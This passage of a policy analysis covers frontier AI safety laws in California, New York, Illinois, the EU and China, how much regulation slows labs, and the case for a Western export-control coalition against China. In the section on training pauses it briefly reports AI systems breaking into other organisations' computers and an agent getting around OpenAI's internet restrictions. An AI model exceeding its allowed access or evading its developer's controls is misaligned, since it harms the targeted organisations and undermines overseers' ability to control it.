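Illinois went further, becoming the first state to require a yearly independent audit, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). An earlier text of the bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, starts the audits in 2028 and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. It also bars large developers from operating a frontier model in the state unless they file a statement about who owns and runs the company. New York requires a similar filing, according to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*.

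Lawyers disagree about whether the three state frontier AI laws form a patchwork. Levi and colleagues call them an emerging one, while Davis Wright Tremaine says in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) that the laws are so similar that they have created a national standard in practice. The texts support the second view. California and Illinois define catastrophic risk in almost the same words, and a company that hires an auditor and reports incidents within 72 hours will have dealt with the main differences. The industry's count of 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025 covers AI laws of every kind. Those may well burden a company that sells AI products in many states, but that is a different problem from slowing the training of frontier models.

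Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to document them and summarise their training data. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold, poses "systemic risk". Its developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks it finds and report serious incidents. The Act also requires systems for "high-risk" uses, such as hiring and medical devices, to be assessed before sale. In July 2026 the EU postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review, but kept the duties on frontier models.

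| | Duties before or at release | Who can stop a dangerous model | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Safety plan and risk summary | Nobody, under this law | $1 million per violation |
| New York | Similar, plus a filing with the state | Nobody, under this law | $1 million for a first violation |
| Illinois | Similar, plus a filing; yearly audits from 2028 | Nobody, under this law | $1 million, then $3 million |
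| European Union | Documentation; testing and risk reduction for the largest models | The European Commission | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| China | Security assessment and registration for many public services | The internet regulator | Depends on which law the company broke |

Two law firms report different fines for repeat violations of New York's RAISE Act. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) gives $3 million, while Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* gives a maximum of $1 million per violation. Both amounts are small compared with EU fines, which could reach $1.5 billion for a company with $50 billion in revenue. That is 1,500 times California's maximum for a single violation.

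The federal government can also stop a model. Citing national security, the Commerce Department shut down Anthropic's Fable 5 for 18 days, longer than any interruption the three state laws require.

### What China checks

Chinese companies must meet more regulatory requirements before a launch than American ones. Since August 2023, a company that offers the Chinese public a generative AI service capable of influencing opinion has had to pass a security assessment and register its algorithm. Since September 2025, it has also had to label AI-generated content visibly and in the file's metadata. Rules on human-like AI companions took effect on 15 July 2026, and the South China Morning Post reported that ByteDance and Alibaba would disable their custom human-like agents as the date approached.

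But most of the assessment concerns content control. A technical standard from February 2024 lists 31 risks, beginning with content that violates "core socialist values". Testers ask the model at least 1,000 questions, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a set of permitted ones, so a company can't pass by making its model refuse everything.

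California's law covers different dangers, such as a model helping to build a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without supervision. A model can pass the Chinese test and still be dangerous in these ways. GLM-5.2 may be an example, since it never refused CAISI's exploit-building tasks. However, CAISI tested the published weights, while China's rules cover services offered to the Chinese public.

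China's rules contradict the claim that its companies launch products without constraint, but they don't show that Beijing has accepted American-style safety testing. The government can also relax its rules faster than a democracy can. Abiri notes that Beijing tries to keep oversight flexible enough not to slow development.

### How much rules slow companies

One of the few measured regulatory delays is in China, where Baidu held back its chatbot, ERNIE Bot, for about six months in 2023. Abiri attributes the delay to the security assessment. But Baidu announced the bot in March, the rules took effect in mid-August, and the public got access at the end of that month, so Baidu spent most of the delay waiting for the approval procedure to be in place. Eleven companies had approval within three weeks of the rules taking effect, though they may have started preparing earlier. By March 2025, 346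 services had registered.

European customers have also had to wait for AI products. Google opened its Bard chatbot to the EU in July 2023, almost four months after Americans and Britons first got it. Ireland's privacy regulator had raised questions about it. Apple's AI features reached European iPhones about five months late, and Apple blamed competition law. Neither delay came from a safety law, stopped the company from working on its next model, or affected the American lead over China.

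Figures for the cost of compliance are weak on both sides. CCIA, a trade group for technology companies, estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. But $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue it expects from faster AI adoption, and Broadband Breakfast notes that the estimate rests on the group's own assumptions. The European Commission, which proposed the AI Act, also relied on a forecast. Its 2021 impact assessment put the cost of the law's requirements at €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth €170,000, or about 4%.

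There is one actual cost figure for outside scrutiny of a frontier laboratory. *California is deciding who may verify AI*, from Senator Jerry McNerney's office, reports that METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, used about $400,000 worth of OpenAI's models when it investigated the Hugging Face attack, which OpenAI provided free. The figure excludes METR's staff, and a full yearly audit could cost much more, but $400,000 is less than 0.1% of the revenue at which the heaviest duties in the state laws begin.

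Abiri goes further and argues, mostly with evidence from other industries, that good rules speed up innovation. British financial start-ups that tested products under a regulator's supervision raised more money, and he reads 58 studies of environmental rules as showing that such rules encourage innovation. But the start-ups had to apply and be accepted, so they may have been better companies already. He also cites the American drug regulator, whose median review time fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after reforms that gave it fees and deadlines. This shows that a well-funded regulator can work faster, but a ten-month review of each AI model would still take longer than the American lead.

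The best evidence that digital rules do harm comes from the EU's privacy law, the GDPR. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), Rebecca Janssen and colleagues found that about a third of the apps in Google's store disappeared after the law took effect, and that the number of new apps fell by half. Rules that apply to every small developer can therefore reduce innovation substantially.

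### Why Europe is behind

Europe was already behind when the AI Act came into force in August 2024, so the Act can't have caused the gap. The GDPR and companies' expectations of the new law may have contributed. But Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness, which also criticises EU regulation, identifies other large handicaps. The EU raised 5% of the world's venture capital, compared with 52% for the United States, and its companies paid two to three times as much for electricity as US companies. The legal scholar Anu Bradford, whom Abiri cites, adds fragmented capital markets, harsh bankruptcy rules, restrictive immigration policy and inflexible labour markets. The EU also has 24 official languages, which makes it harder for a new company to grow quickly across the single market.

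Britain is a rough test of whether lighter regulation attracts AI investment. It left the EU in 2020, never adopted the AI Act and has no frontier AI law of its own. According to Stanford's AI Index, it attracted $4.5 billion of private AI investment in 2024, compared with $109 billion in the United States. Its best-known AI laboratory, DeepMind, has belonged to Google since 2014. Light rules did not bring Britain American levels of investment, but it kept a privacy law much like the GDPR, so we can learn little about that law's effect from the comparison.

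### Who bears the cost

A fixed cost is harder on a small company than on a large one. After America's Dodd-Frank Act tightened banking rules, 90% of small banks reported higher compliance costs, and many stopped offering some kinds of loan. The trade group CCIA similarly warns that state AI laws could lead small businesses to pull out of some states.

The frontier laws avoid much of this problem. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that New York's rules for frontier developers don't cover companies that only use or build on other firms' models. The burden on covered developers is still uneven. A hypothetical $5 million audit would cost 1% of revenue for a company just over the $500 million threshold and 0.01% for one with $50 billion. If audits are expensive, they will protect the largest laboratories from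 new American competitors.

The threshold may also favour Chinese developers. DeepSeek's V3, the model underlying R1, uses 37 billion parameters for each fragment of text and trained on 14.8 trillion fragments:

6 × 3.7 × 10¹⁰ × 1.48 × 10¹³ ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

That is a thirtieth of the American threshold. A Chinese laboratory that gets more out of less compute can sell to Americans without any of these duties, while its American competitor has to publish risk assessments and pay for an audit. Newer Chinese models may use enough compute to cross the threshold. California's law requires officials to review its definitions every year from 2027, so the state could correct the imbalance.

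### A few weeks against several months

In the summer of 2026, the laboratories' own pauses showed how far a short delay sets back training. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, Axios reported, and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

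The frontier usually advances 14 to 15 points a year on Epoch AI's index, so two weeks of progress is just over half a point. That is far smaller than the uncertainty in a single model's score, so nobody could detect the loss in test results. Two weeks is about 7% of a seven-month lead, and even that overstates the loss, because much of OpenAI's work continued. The company began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September.

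OpenAI's second pause was more serious. In September it stopped training its most capable models, with no end date, after an agent got around its internet restrictions. It also shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra planned for October, according to Reuters. A complete three-month stop would erase over 40% of a seven-month lead if Chinese laboratories carried on as before.

How often a delay recurs and what it delays matter as much as its length. If a law adds a two-week check before every release, and the laboratory trains its next model in the meantime, each model comes out two weeks late, so a seven-month lead falls to six and a half months and stays there. If the laboratory instead stops all training for two weeks every quarter, it loses about 1.8 months a year, and the lead is gone in less than four years. The American state laws require neither the check nor the pauses. The objection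 that regulation loses the race to China applies much more to a law that repeatedly stops training than to one that makes laboratories publish a report.

An American delay would also partly slow China. Arbel and Tokson argue that AI knowledge leaks so fast that the leader's progress speeds up its rivals. DeepSeek released R1 four months after OpenAI's first reasoning model showed that the approach worked. If half of a Chinese laboratory's progress came from watching or copying American models, a four-week American delay would shorten the American lead by only about two weeks. That share is hypothetical, and nobody has measured the real one.

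Arbel and Tokson conclude that an American lead is worth having but doesn't justify exempting AI from the cost-benefit analysis applied to drugs, cars and power stations. Their argument is weakest on AI that improves itself. They predict that diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity will limit it, but if they are wrong, a few weeks could matter a great deal when progress accelerates.

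That moment is also when Aschenbrenner wants the leading country to take its six-month safety pause. Someone who shares his reasoning can object to a two-week test because it is badly designed, but not just because it takes two weeks, since his plan would spend about 13 times as long on safety. OpenAI and Anthropic paused without orders from a regulator, because their systems had broken into other organisations' computers or slipped past the companies' controls. A rule that prevented such accidents could therefore save a laboratory more time than it took to follow.

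## The case for a Western coalition and its record so far

One ally selling China the machines that print the most advanced chips could shrink America's lead more than anything in the American safety laws now in force. This dependence on allies is the starting point for Premise 5, which is that the United States would keep its lead better in a coalition than alone, with acceptable drawbacks. "Coalition" can mean a few governments that refuse to sell China certain machines, or several dozen that agree to build on American AI. There is good evidence that the smaller group has limited Chinese chipmaking, but much less that the larger one helps America keep its lead.

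### Amodei's entente and Anthropic's two scenarios

In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei proposes an "entente", a term he credits to work at RAND. A coalition of democracies would get ahead in powerful AI by securing its own supply chain, building fast and keeping chips and chipmaking equipment from its adversaries. It would use AI to gain military superiority, and would offer a share of AI's benefits to any country that supported its strategy. As more countries accepted, the holdouts would become isolated, and eventually they too would be better off giving up the contest and taking the same offer.

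Amodei asks only for a clear advantage, even a temporary one, though Arena Magazine's *Life, Liberty, and Superintelligence* reads the essay as hoping for the long-term hegemony of Western democracies. Amodei compares the offer to Atoms for Peace, the American programme that helped other countries with civilian nuclear power from the 1950s. Sharing nuclear technology in that era also carried risks. India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a Canadian-supplied reactor that used American heavy water.

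Anthropic developed the argument in its May 2026 essay through two scenarios for 2028. In the good one, Washington has tightened chip controls, curbed distillation and promoted American AI abroad, and American models lead by 12 to 24 months. When an American laboratory makes an advance like Mythos Preview, China does not match it until 2029 or 2030. Chinese companies sell little AI outside a narrow group of autocracies. In the bad scenario, Washington has left the loopholes open and Chinese models are only a few months behind. China puts them to use faster than America does, and Huawei and Alibaba run data centres across poorer countries.

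The bad scenario looks a lot like 2026, when the gap in general ability was six to eight months. Anthropic also leaves out two scenarios that matter for premise 5: one in which the controls tighten and China keeps up anyway, and one in which America pulls ahead and its partners drift away.

Anthropic's main claim about allies is that the lead and the coalition reinforce each other. A large lead makes America a more attractive partner, and more partners mean a bigger market for American AI and more influence over its rules, which in turn extend the lead. How far this goes depends on the strength of each link. Suppose every extra month of lead attracts partners who together add r months to it. Those months attract more partners, and as long as r is below 1, one month eventually becomes

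1 + r + r² + … = 1 ÷ (1 − r) months

A one-month lead becomes 1.25 months if r is 0.2 and two months if r is 0.5. The lead would grow without limit only if r reached 1. Anthropic doesn't estimate the effect. The effect would be small for partners who only buy AI, and most partners would be in that position in Anthropic's good scenario, where every frontier laboratory is American and Anthropic is one of the sellers.

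### Who holds the scarce steps

Some partners supply things America can't replace. Nvidia designs its chips in California, but TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan, using Dutch lithography machines, Japanese chemicals and South Korean memory.

| Step | Where the main suppliers are |
|---|---|
| Chip design and design software | United States |
| Extreme ultraviolet lithography | Netherlands (ASML), with German mirrors and an American-made light source |
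| Light-sensitive chemicals, silicon wafers and coating machines | Japan |
| Machines for etching and depositing layers | United States and Japan |
| Manufacture of the most advanced logic chips | Taiwan (TSMC) |
| High-bandwidth memory | South Korea (SK Hynix and Samsung), and the United States |

A ban is easiest to maintain when very few countries can break it. Suppose each country that makes a certain machine has a 90% chance of refusing to sell it to China for five years, whatever the others do. The ban then has a 90% chance of lasting if one country makes the machine, 59% if five do (0.9⁵), and 7% if 25 do. A coalition meant to deny China a product therefore needs every country that makes it and gains nothing from the rest, whereas a coalition meant to spread American AI needs as many members as it can get.

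### What CoCom achieved

The United States has previously led a coalition that denied strategic goods to its rivals. From 1950 to 1994, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) restricted sales of these goods to the Soviet bloc and China. By the end, its 17 members were Japan, Australia and most of NATO. They never signed a treaty, but their delegates met in Paris and kept lists of weapons, nuclear goods and civilian goods with military uses. A government that wanted to sell a listed item had to ask the others for an exception, and any of them could block it. Each government enforced the decisions under its own laws.

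The members disagreed from the start, because Western Europe had more trade with the East to lose than America did. They cut the lists sharply in 1954 under British pressure. During the Korean War they had put tighter limits on China than on the Soviet Union, but Britain dropped the extra limits on its own in 1957. In 1982 President Reagan tried to stop European companies that used American technology from supplying a Soviet gas pipeline. Britain and France ordered their companies to carry out the contracts, and Reagan lifted the ban within five months.

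Soviet buyers also got around CoCom's export controls. In the early 1980s Toshiba Machine of Japan sold the Soviet Union four large milling machines that could shape quieter submarine propellers, and the Norwegian state company Kongsberg supplied the controllers. Toshiba Machine had told the Japanese authorities that it was exporting simpler equipment. The governments learned of the sale only after an employee of a trading company involved in it wrote to CoCom. Other goods reached the Soviet Union through neutral countries such as Austria and Sweden, and Soviet spies stole designs.

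Scholars disagree about how much CoCom achieved. The economist Gunnar Adler-Karlsson concluded in *Western Economic Warfare* (1968) that the embargo had done little to slow Soviet growth or weapons programmes. In *Economic Containment* (1992), the political scientist Michael Mastanduno viewed the narrower controls more favourably. He found that the allies wouldn't sustain an attempt to weaken the whole Soviet economy but did maintain a long embargo on technology of direct military use. The embargo worked best when America followed the rules it asked of others. In the 1970s America became the member that sought the most exceptions, which made it harder to refuse other members' requests.

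Soviet computers did fall far behind. In the late 1960s Soviet planners chose to copy IBM's System/360 instead of developing their own designs, and the copies came out years after the originals. But central planning would have held the industry back anyway, so CoCom alone doesn't explain the gap.

CoCom's target was also easier to isolate than China. The Soviet Union was a minor customer for most Western industries, while China is one of the largest markets for chipmaking equipment and can retaliate by withholding rare earths. CoCom revised its lists every few years, whereas Nvidia now releases a new generation of chips about once a year. Customs checks also can't stop downloads of model weights. But a coalition can control supply more easily in one respect today, because only ASML makes extreme ultraviolet machines, while many companies in many countries could make most of the goods on CoCom's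 lists.

### The Netherlands, Japan and the United States

The best modern example of allies denying technology to a rival is the restriction of chipmaking equipment sales to China by the United States, the Netherlands and Japan. The Netherlands has kept extreme ultraviolet lithography machines from China since 2019, when it declined to renew ASML's export licence after American lobbying. In October 2022 the United States restricted its own toolmakers' sales to China. ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron could have picked up some of the lost business, so American officials pressed the Dutch and Japanese governments to follow and reached an unpublished understanding with them in January 2023.

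Japan began requiring export licences for 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment in July 2023. In September the Netherlands did the same for ASML's more advanced deep-ultraviolet machines. Neither government named China in its rules. A year later the Dutch extended their controls to two older models that the United States had been trying to restrict directly.

This is what premise 5 predicts. American controls alone would have cost American toolmakers sales without keeping comparable Japanese machines out of China. They would have been weakest in lithography, where the suppliers are Dutch and Japanese. With the allies' help, the controls still hold Chinese chipmakers to about half the transistor density of TSMC's best process.

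But the Dutch rule came almost 11 months after the American one, and Chinese chipmakers used the gap to stock up on machines. China's share of ASML's machine sales rose from 14% in 2022 to 29% in 2023. Anthropic now wants tighter limits on deep-ultraviolet machines and on the servicing that keeps those already in China running.

The allies also suffered losses for helping. Three days after the Dutch published their rules, China announced that exports of gallium and germanium would require licences. A worse crisis followed in 2025 over Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker with a Chinese parent. America's short-lived Affiliates Rule would have restricted the company. The day after the rule appeared, the Dutch government took powers over Nexperia, citing its own worries about the management. China then blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese plant, and carmakers in several countries warned that they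 would run out of basic chips. The Dutch suspended their order in November. A coalition that wants members to accept such losses must be ready to compensate them, and Washington offered the Netherlands no standing arrangement for doing so.

### What Pax Silica's members have signed

The US State Department launched Pax Silica, a much larger grouping, in December 2025 under Jacob Helberg. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), a timeline by a Washington technology think tank, lists the founders as the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. The Hudson Institute reports that Qatar and the United Arab Emirates joined next. The EU joined in June, according to the European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026). By August there were 25 signatories.

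Accounts differ on whether the Netherlands, the most important country for lithography, was a founder of Pax Silica. Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* counts it among the founders, but ITIF doesn't. NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential* reports that the Dutch did attend the launch.

It can be unclear who belongs because membership involves so few duties. The *Pax Silica Declaration* uses verbs such as "recognize", "support" and "intend". Signatories say they will "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" to the full range of AI technology, and will take complementary action against unfair trade practices "as appropriate". They agreed on no list of controlled goods, voting procedure or penalties, and the declaration doesn't mention China.

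The projects have also been modest. In June, the State Department presented PaxPass, an application to speed up shipments of AI goods, with $50 million of American money, according to Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026). By comparison, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $50 million on capital projects every 36 minutes in 2026.

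The Philippines joined Pax Silica in April, and the State Department announced an economic security zone of 16.2 square kilometres north of Manila, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Dissecting the “Pax” in Pax Silica and Manila’s Opportunity*. By November, tens of thousands of Filipinos were protesting against the zone, according to Maxwell (2026), in *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF as Tens of Thousands Protest*.

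Ten participants went a little further in the San Francisco Declaration of 15 November 2026, which Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reprints. They agreed to define a "sensitive technology" as, roughly, anything essential to AI supply chains whose theft or transfer would give hostile actors a military or intelligence advantage, or economic leverage. They also resolved to set up working groups, five of which are proposed. CoCom's lists would have had to start from a shared definition like this, but the ten governments haven't named any items. A footnote records that "super intelligence" means "artificial intelligence" to some of them, so they hadn't agreed on what to call the technology.

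| American-led arrangement | Governments | What they agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment controls, 2023 | 3 | Licences for specified machines, in national law |
| San Francisco Declaration, November 2026 | 10 | Definitions, and working groups to come |
| Pax Silica Declaration, from December 2025 | 25 by August 2026 | Shared aims |
| AI Opportunity Statement, June 2026 | 35 | A shared vision of access to AI |

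The more governments an arrangement includes, the less they have agreed to do. Ten governments that want to protect AI supply chains together signed the San Francisco Declaration, but the Netherlands, home of ASML, and Taiwan, home of TSMC, did not. The Dutch still enforce their own export controls, and Taiwan cooperates with Washington in other ways. Their absence suggests that efforts to deny China technology are happening outside Pax Silica.

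### A rival organisation and a draft letter

On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found the World AI Cooperation Organisation (WAICO). *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental body that will promote international cooperation and keep AI "beneficial, safe and fair". AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) lists Russia, Belarus, Cuba and Venezuela among the founders, but also Brazil and Serbia. Indonesia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan signed too. Apart from China, none of these countries makes advanced chips.

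In August, Reuters reported that the State Department had drafted an undated letter to the 35 signatories of the AI Opportunity Statement (AsiaOne, *US to tell partners they must pick sides in AI race*, 2026). It was meant to tell partners that they couldn't belong to both camps: "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing." The tone had changed since the launch of Pax Silica, when the State Department insisted that it wasn't meant to isolate any country, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026).

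Reuters couldn't establish when the letter would be sent or whether officials would change it first, and the State Department has not confirmed sending it. The department has since made much the same point publicly, saying that trusted partners can't be "substantively engaging in initiatives that advance a competing vision for super intelligence" (Associated Press report in The Korea Times, *As US and China form AI blocs, countries are increasingly torn*, October 2026). The word "substantively" leaves room for a member to join WAICO and do very little there.

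Kazakhstan is the test case because it is the only country known to have joined both groupings. Its AI minister signed the Pax Silica declaration in Washington in June and was in Shanghai three weeks later, according to *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives*, a commentary from RUSI, a London defence institute. At Shanghai's AI conference, President Tokayev stood at Xi's right for the group photograph and told the audience that no country should remain only a consumer of AI.

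Kazakhstan depends heavily on American technology. Both of its national supercomputers run on Nvidia H200s, and the first arrived late because the country had to wait for an American export licence. Its two main Kazakh-language models use weights that Meta published. Its planned data-centre site at Ekibastuz is supposed to hold 100,000 Nvidia chips at a cost of $10 billion. Chinese investment in Kazakhstan, meanwhile, reached a record $2.8 billion in 2025.

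Whether to hedge in this way is partly a question of how seriously a country takes the American threat. Suppose it values its American partnerships at 10 and what it gains from joining China's grouping at 3. Belonging to both pays as long as

chance of losing the American partnerships × 10 < 3

so the country should leave WAICO only if it thinks that chance is above 30%. So far Kazakhstan has had little reason to think so. On 29 September, six weeks after the Reuters report, American officials were in Astana discussing joint AI projects, as Qazinform's *Kazakhstan, US discuss AI and digital cooperation at C5+1 conference in Astana* describes. Washington could make the threat credible by holding up Kazakhstan's chip licences, but it would then risk losing the minerals for which it wanted Kazakhstan as a partner.

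Countries with closer ties to Washington hedge as well. Singapore signed the San Francisco Declaration and has said it is considering WAICO. Mari Pangestu, a senior economic adviser to Indonesia's government, wants her country to be part of both and "choose the best system". Humain, a Saudi state-backed company, is buying Nvidia chips, and in September it launched a platform built on a Chinese open-weight model. Even Japan won't rule out Chinese models for low-risk uses, according to Takahiro Tsuchiya, a professor in Kyoto.

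Countries that hedge between the United States and China do more damage to the plan to spread American AI than to the plan to deny China chips. A government can easily sign both sides' declarations, but it can't buy a Chinese equivalent of Nvidia's best chip, because Huawei has none to sell. A coalition member would undermine the plan to deny China chips if it let its chips reach Chinese companies, and even a member that has never signed anything in Shanghai could do this.

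### Neither Western nor democratic

Amodei wrote of a coalition of democracies, and Anthropic argues that democratically elected governments should be the ones to shape AI's rules. The existing coalition is not limited to democracies. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, which signed in San Francisco, are monarchies without elected national governments, and Kazakhstan, which signed the original declaration, is an authoritarian state. Neither text contains the word "democracy." WAICO, by contrast, includes Brazil and Indonesia, two of the world's largest democracies. The coalition is also mostly outside Europe. Of the ten governments that signed in San Francisco, seven are in Asia, counting Israel and the Gulf states, and only Britain is in Europe.

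Critics on the left object to the moral argument for a coalition. Current Affairs, a socialist magazine, calls Amodei's division of countries into good democracies and bad autocracies "shockingly simplistic", given the American government's recent actions abroad.

A defender of the coalition can reply that effective alliances have rarely consisted only of democracies. Portugal was a dictatorship for its first two decades in CoCom, and a military junta ran Greece from 1967 to 1974. If the aim is to keep chips from China's army, a monarchy that guards them well is more useful than a democracy that doesn't. This is a reasonable defence of the strategy, but it gives up a large part of the justification, because Anthropic's main fear is that AI will make repression easier. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), a Washington think tank, saw AI exports as a way to win over "swing states" but warned that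 authoritarian partners could misuse the technology. A coalition that supplies such governments with the best chips may slow China's AI development while strengthening repression elsewhere.

### Whether allies can rely on Washington

Partners who give up Chinese trade need to know what they will get in return, but American policy keeps changing. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 left Poland, Portugal, Israel and Singapore off its list of favoured partners. Israel and Singapore became founding members of Pax Silica 11 months later. In January 2026 Trump threatened eight European countries, including the Netherlands, with tariffs over Greenland, then withdrew the threat within days. The shutdown of Fable 5 that June didn't exempt allies.

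Washington also approved exports of Nvidia's H200 chips to China while asking the Netherlands and Japan to keep restricting chipmaking tools. A Dutch minister could fairly ask why ASML should give up sales to China when Nvidia can sell there. Mastanduno's account of the 1970s suggests that the allies will enforce their own controls less strictly if this continues.

The usual reply is that allies have no better choice. Anton Leicht and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment say, in the report carried by The Korea Times, that countries such as Britain and Germany may need to align with America to get chips and data centres. But they add that these countries' access to advanced AI "depends on the whims of policymakers in Washington and Beijing". Dependence can keep a government in a coalition for years, but it also gives that government a reason to pay for alternatives, and Washington loses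 influence over it as those alternatives succeed.

China already offers one alternative. A government that Washington shut out of Pax Silica could download a Chinese model the same day, without joining WAICO. China has also given grants or loans for projects involving AI in at least 77 low- and middle-income countries, according to the research group AidData. Excluding countries would therefore push some of them towards the Chinese technology that Washington wants them to avoid.

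How much this matters depends on what the United States wants. Nigeria's use of a Chinese model in its ministries has almost no effect on which country reaches superintelligence first, but it would be a loss for those who, like David Sacks, want to win by spreading American AI widely. Threatening to exclude countries that hedge between the two sides makes sense only if their chips might be diverted to China or their minerals are essential. Most of the 35 countries on the letter's list probably meet neither condition.

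### Whether a bloc hastens the race

Max Tegmark, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, argues in *The AGI Entente Delusion* that the strategy would fail even if every ally were loyal, and that it is against America's own interests whatever one thinks of China. He says nobody knows how to control a system much more capable than people, and he doesn't expect anyone to learn in time. A coalition that hurried to build one before China did would therefore lose control of it. He would instead have each government set binding safety standards for its own companies, which would still allow powerful AI built for particular tasks.

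Amodei replies that a lead gives more time for safety work. This holds only if the coalition increases the lead more than it increases hostility between the United States and China. Tegmark and Amodei disagree mostly about how hard it is to control AI, and the record of alliances provides no evidence on that question.

Pax Silica, a loose coalition, doesn't seem to have provoked much of a response from China so far, though Chinese officials dislike it. The foreign ministry objected to closed and exclusive groupings the day after the San Francisco signing was announced, and *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), in the state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, calls the signatories "an exclusive small circle". But Premier Li Qiang proposed WAICO, China's own organisation, in July 2025, five months before Pax Silica existed, so it can't have begun as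 a response. Xi also met Trump four days after the declaration and asked for more coordination on AI. A coalition that actually cut China off might provoke a much stronger reaction.

### Power inside the leading country

Anthropic points out that authoritarian rulers have always needed people to carry out surveillance and repression, and that powerful AI may remove this limit. The argument applies to every government. A US president who no longer needed the cooperation of officials, police and soldiers would also be harder to restrain, and a coalition that made one country's AI unbeatable would have helped concentrate that power.

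According to The Decoder, Amodei's central demand in his later essay is that democracies use AI only in ways that don't make them more like their autocratic adversaries. His company lost government business in 2026 for refusing to allow mass domestic surveillance, which shows that upholding this principle can cost a company money, and that a company can't impose it on a government that has other suppliers. In *Locked Down*, Leicht expects governments to bring frontier AI under tighter security control and warns that intelligence agencies or "capricious political appointees" could end up in charge of it.

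The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea could prevent an American president from running the coalition entirely alone by making their supplies conditional on how the coalition used its AI. But none of the declarations gives them the right to set such conditions, so in practice they would have to threaten to stop supplying the United States, which defends them.

### A grouping of middle powers

Some countries would rather bargain with both superpowers than join either. In January 2026 Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, urged middle powers to act together so that the great powers couldn't dictate to them one at a time. In AI, such a group could start with leverage because the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea control lithography, chipmaking chemicals and most high-bandwidth memory. They could ask for guaranteed access to American frontier models in exchange for continued supply. They could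 also promise to help one another if China or America retaliated, which would have been useful to the Netherlands during the Nexperia crisis.

They would find it much harder to build frontier models of their own. France's Mistral recently released a model that outperforms some advanced Chinese ones. But the €1.3 billion that ASML invested in the company in 2025 is about 0.2% of what the four big American companies planned to spend in 2026. Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies doubts that any country besides America and China can build the largest models.

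Dependence on the United States also limits how the middle powers can use their strengths. American law applies to ASML's machines because they contain American parts, and Japan and South Korea rely on American troops. A middle-power grouping could make its members' access to AI more secure and American behaviour more predictable for them. It wouldn't preserve an American lead, and some members would see no reason for it to do so.

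### Narrow agreements that include China

The other alternative is to give up on a common front and look for specific dangers that China also wants to avoid. In 2023, the EU and 28 countries, including China and the United States, signed the Bletchley Declaration, which recognised the risk of serious harm from frontier AI. The incident channel that the US and Chinese governments promised in September 2026 is narrower and potentially more useful, but in mid-November, according to VOA, officials still relied mostly on direct contact.

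Such agreements need far less trust than a ban on superintelligence. If China failed to report an accident through an incident channel, America would be no worse off than without one. But such agreements also achieve less, because an incident channel doesn't slow anyone's training, protect any chips or determine whose technology other countries use. It therefore can't replace a coalition for someone who thinks the lead itself is what matters.

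A government can restrict a rival's access to technology and still negotiate safety rules with it. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on rules to keep their warships and aircraft from colliding at sea, while CoCom, the Western export-control group, was restricting the computers that Moscow could buy. The US and Russian navies still use those rules.
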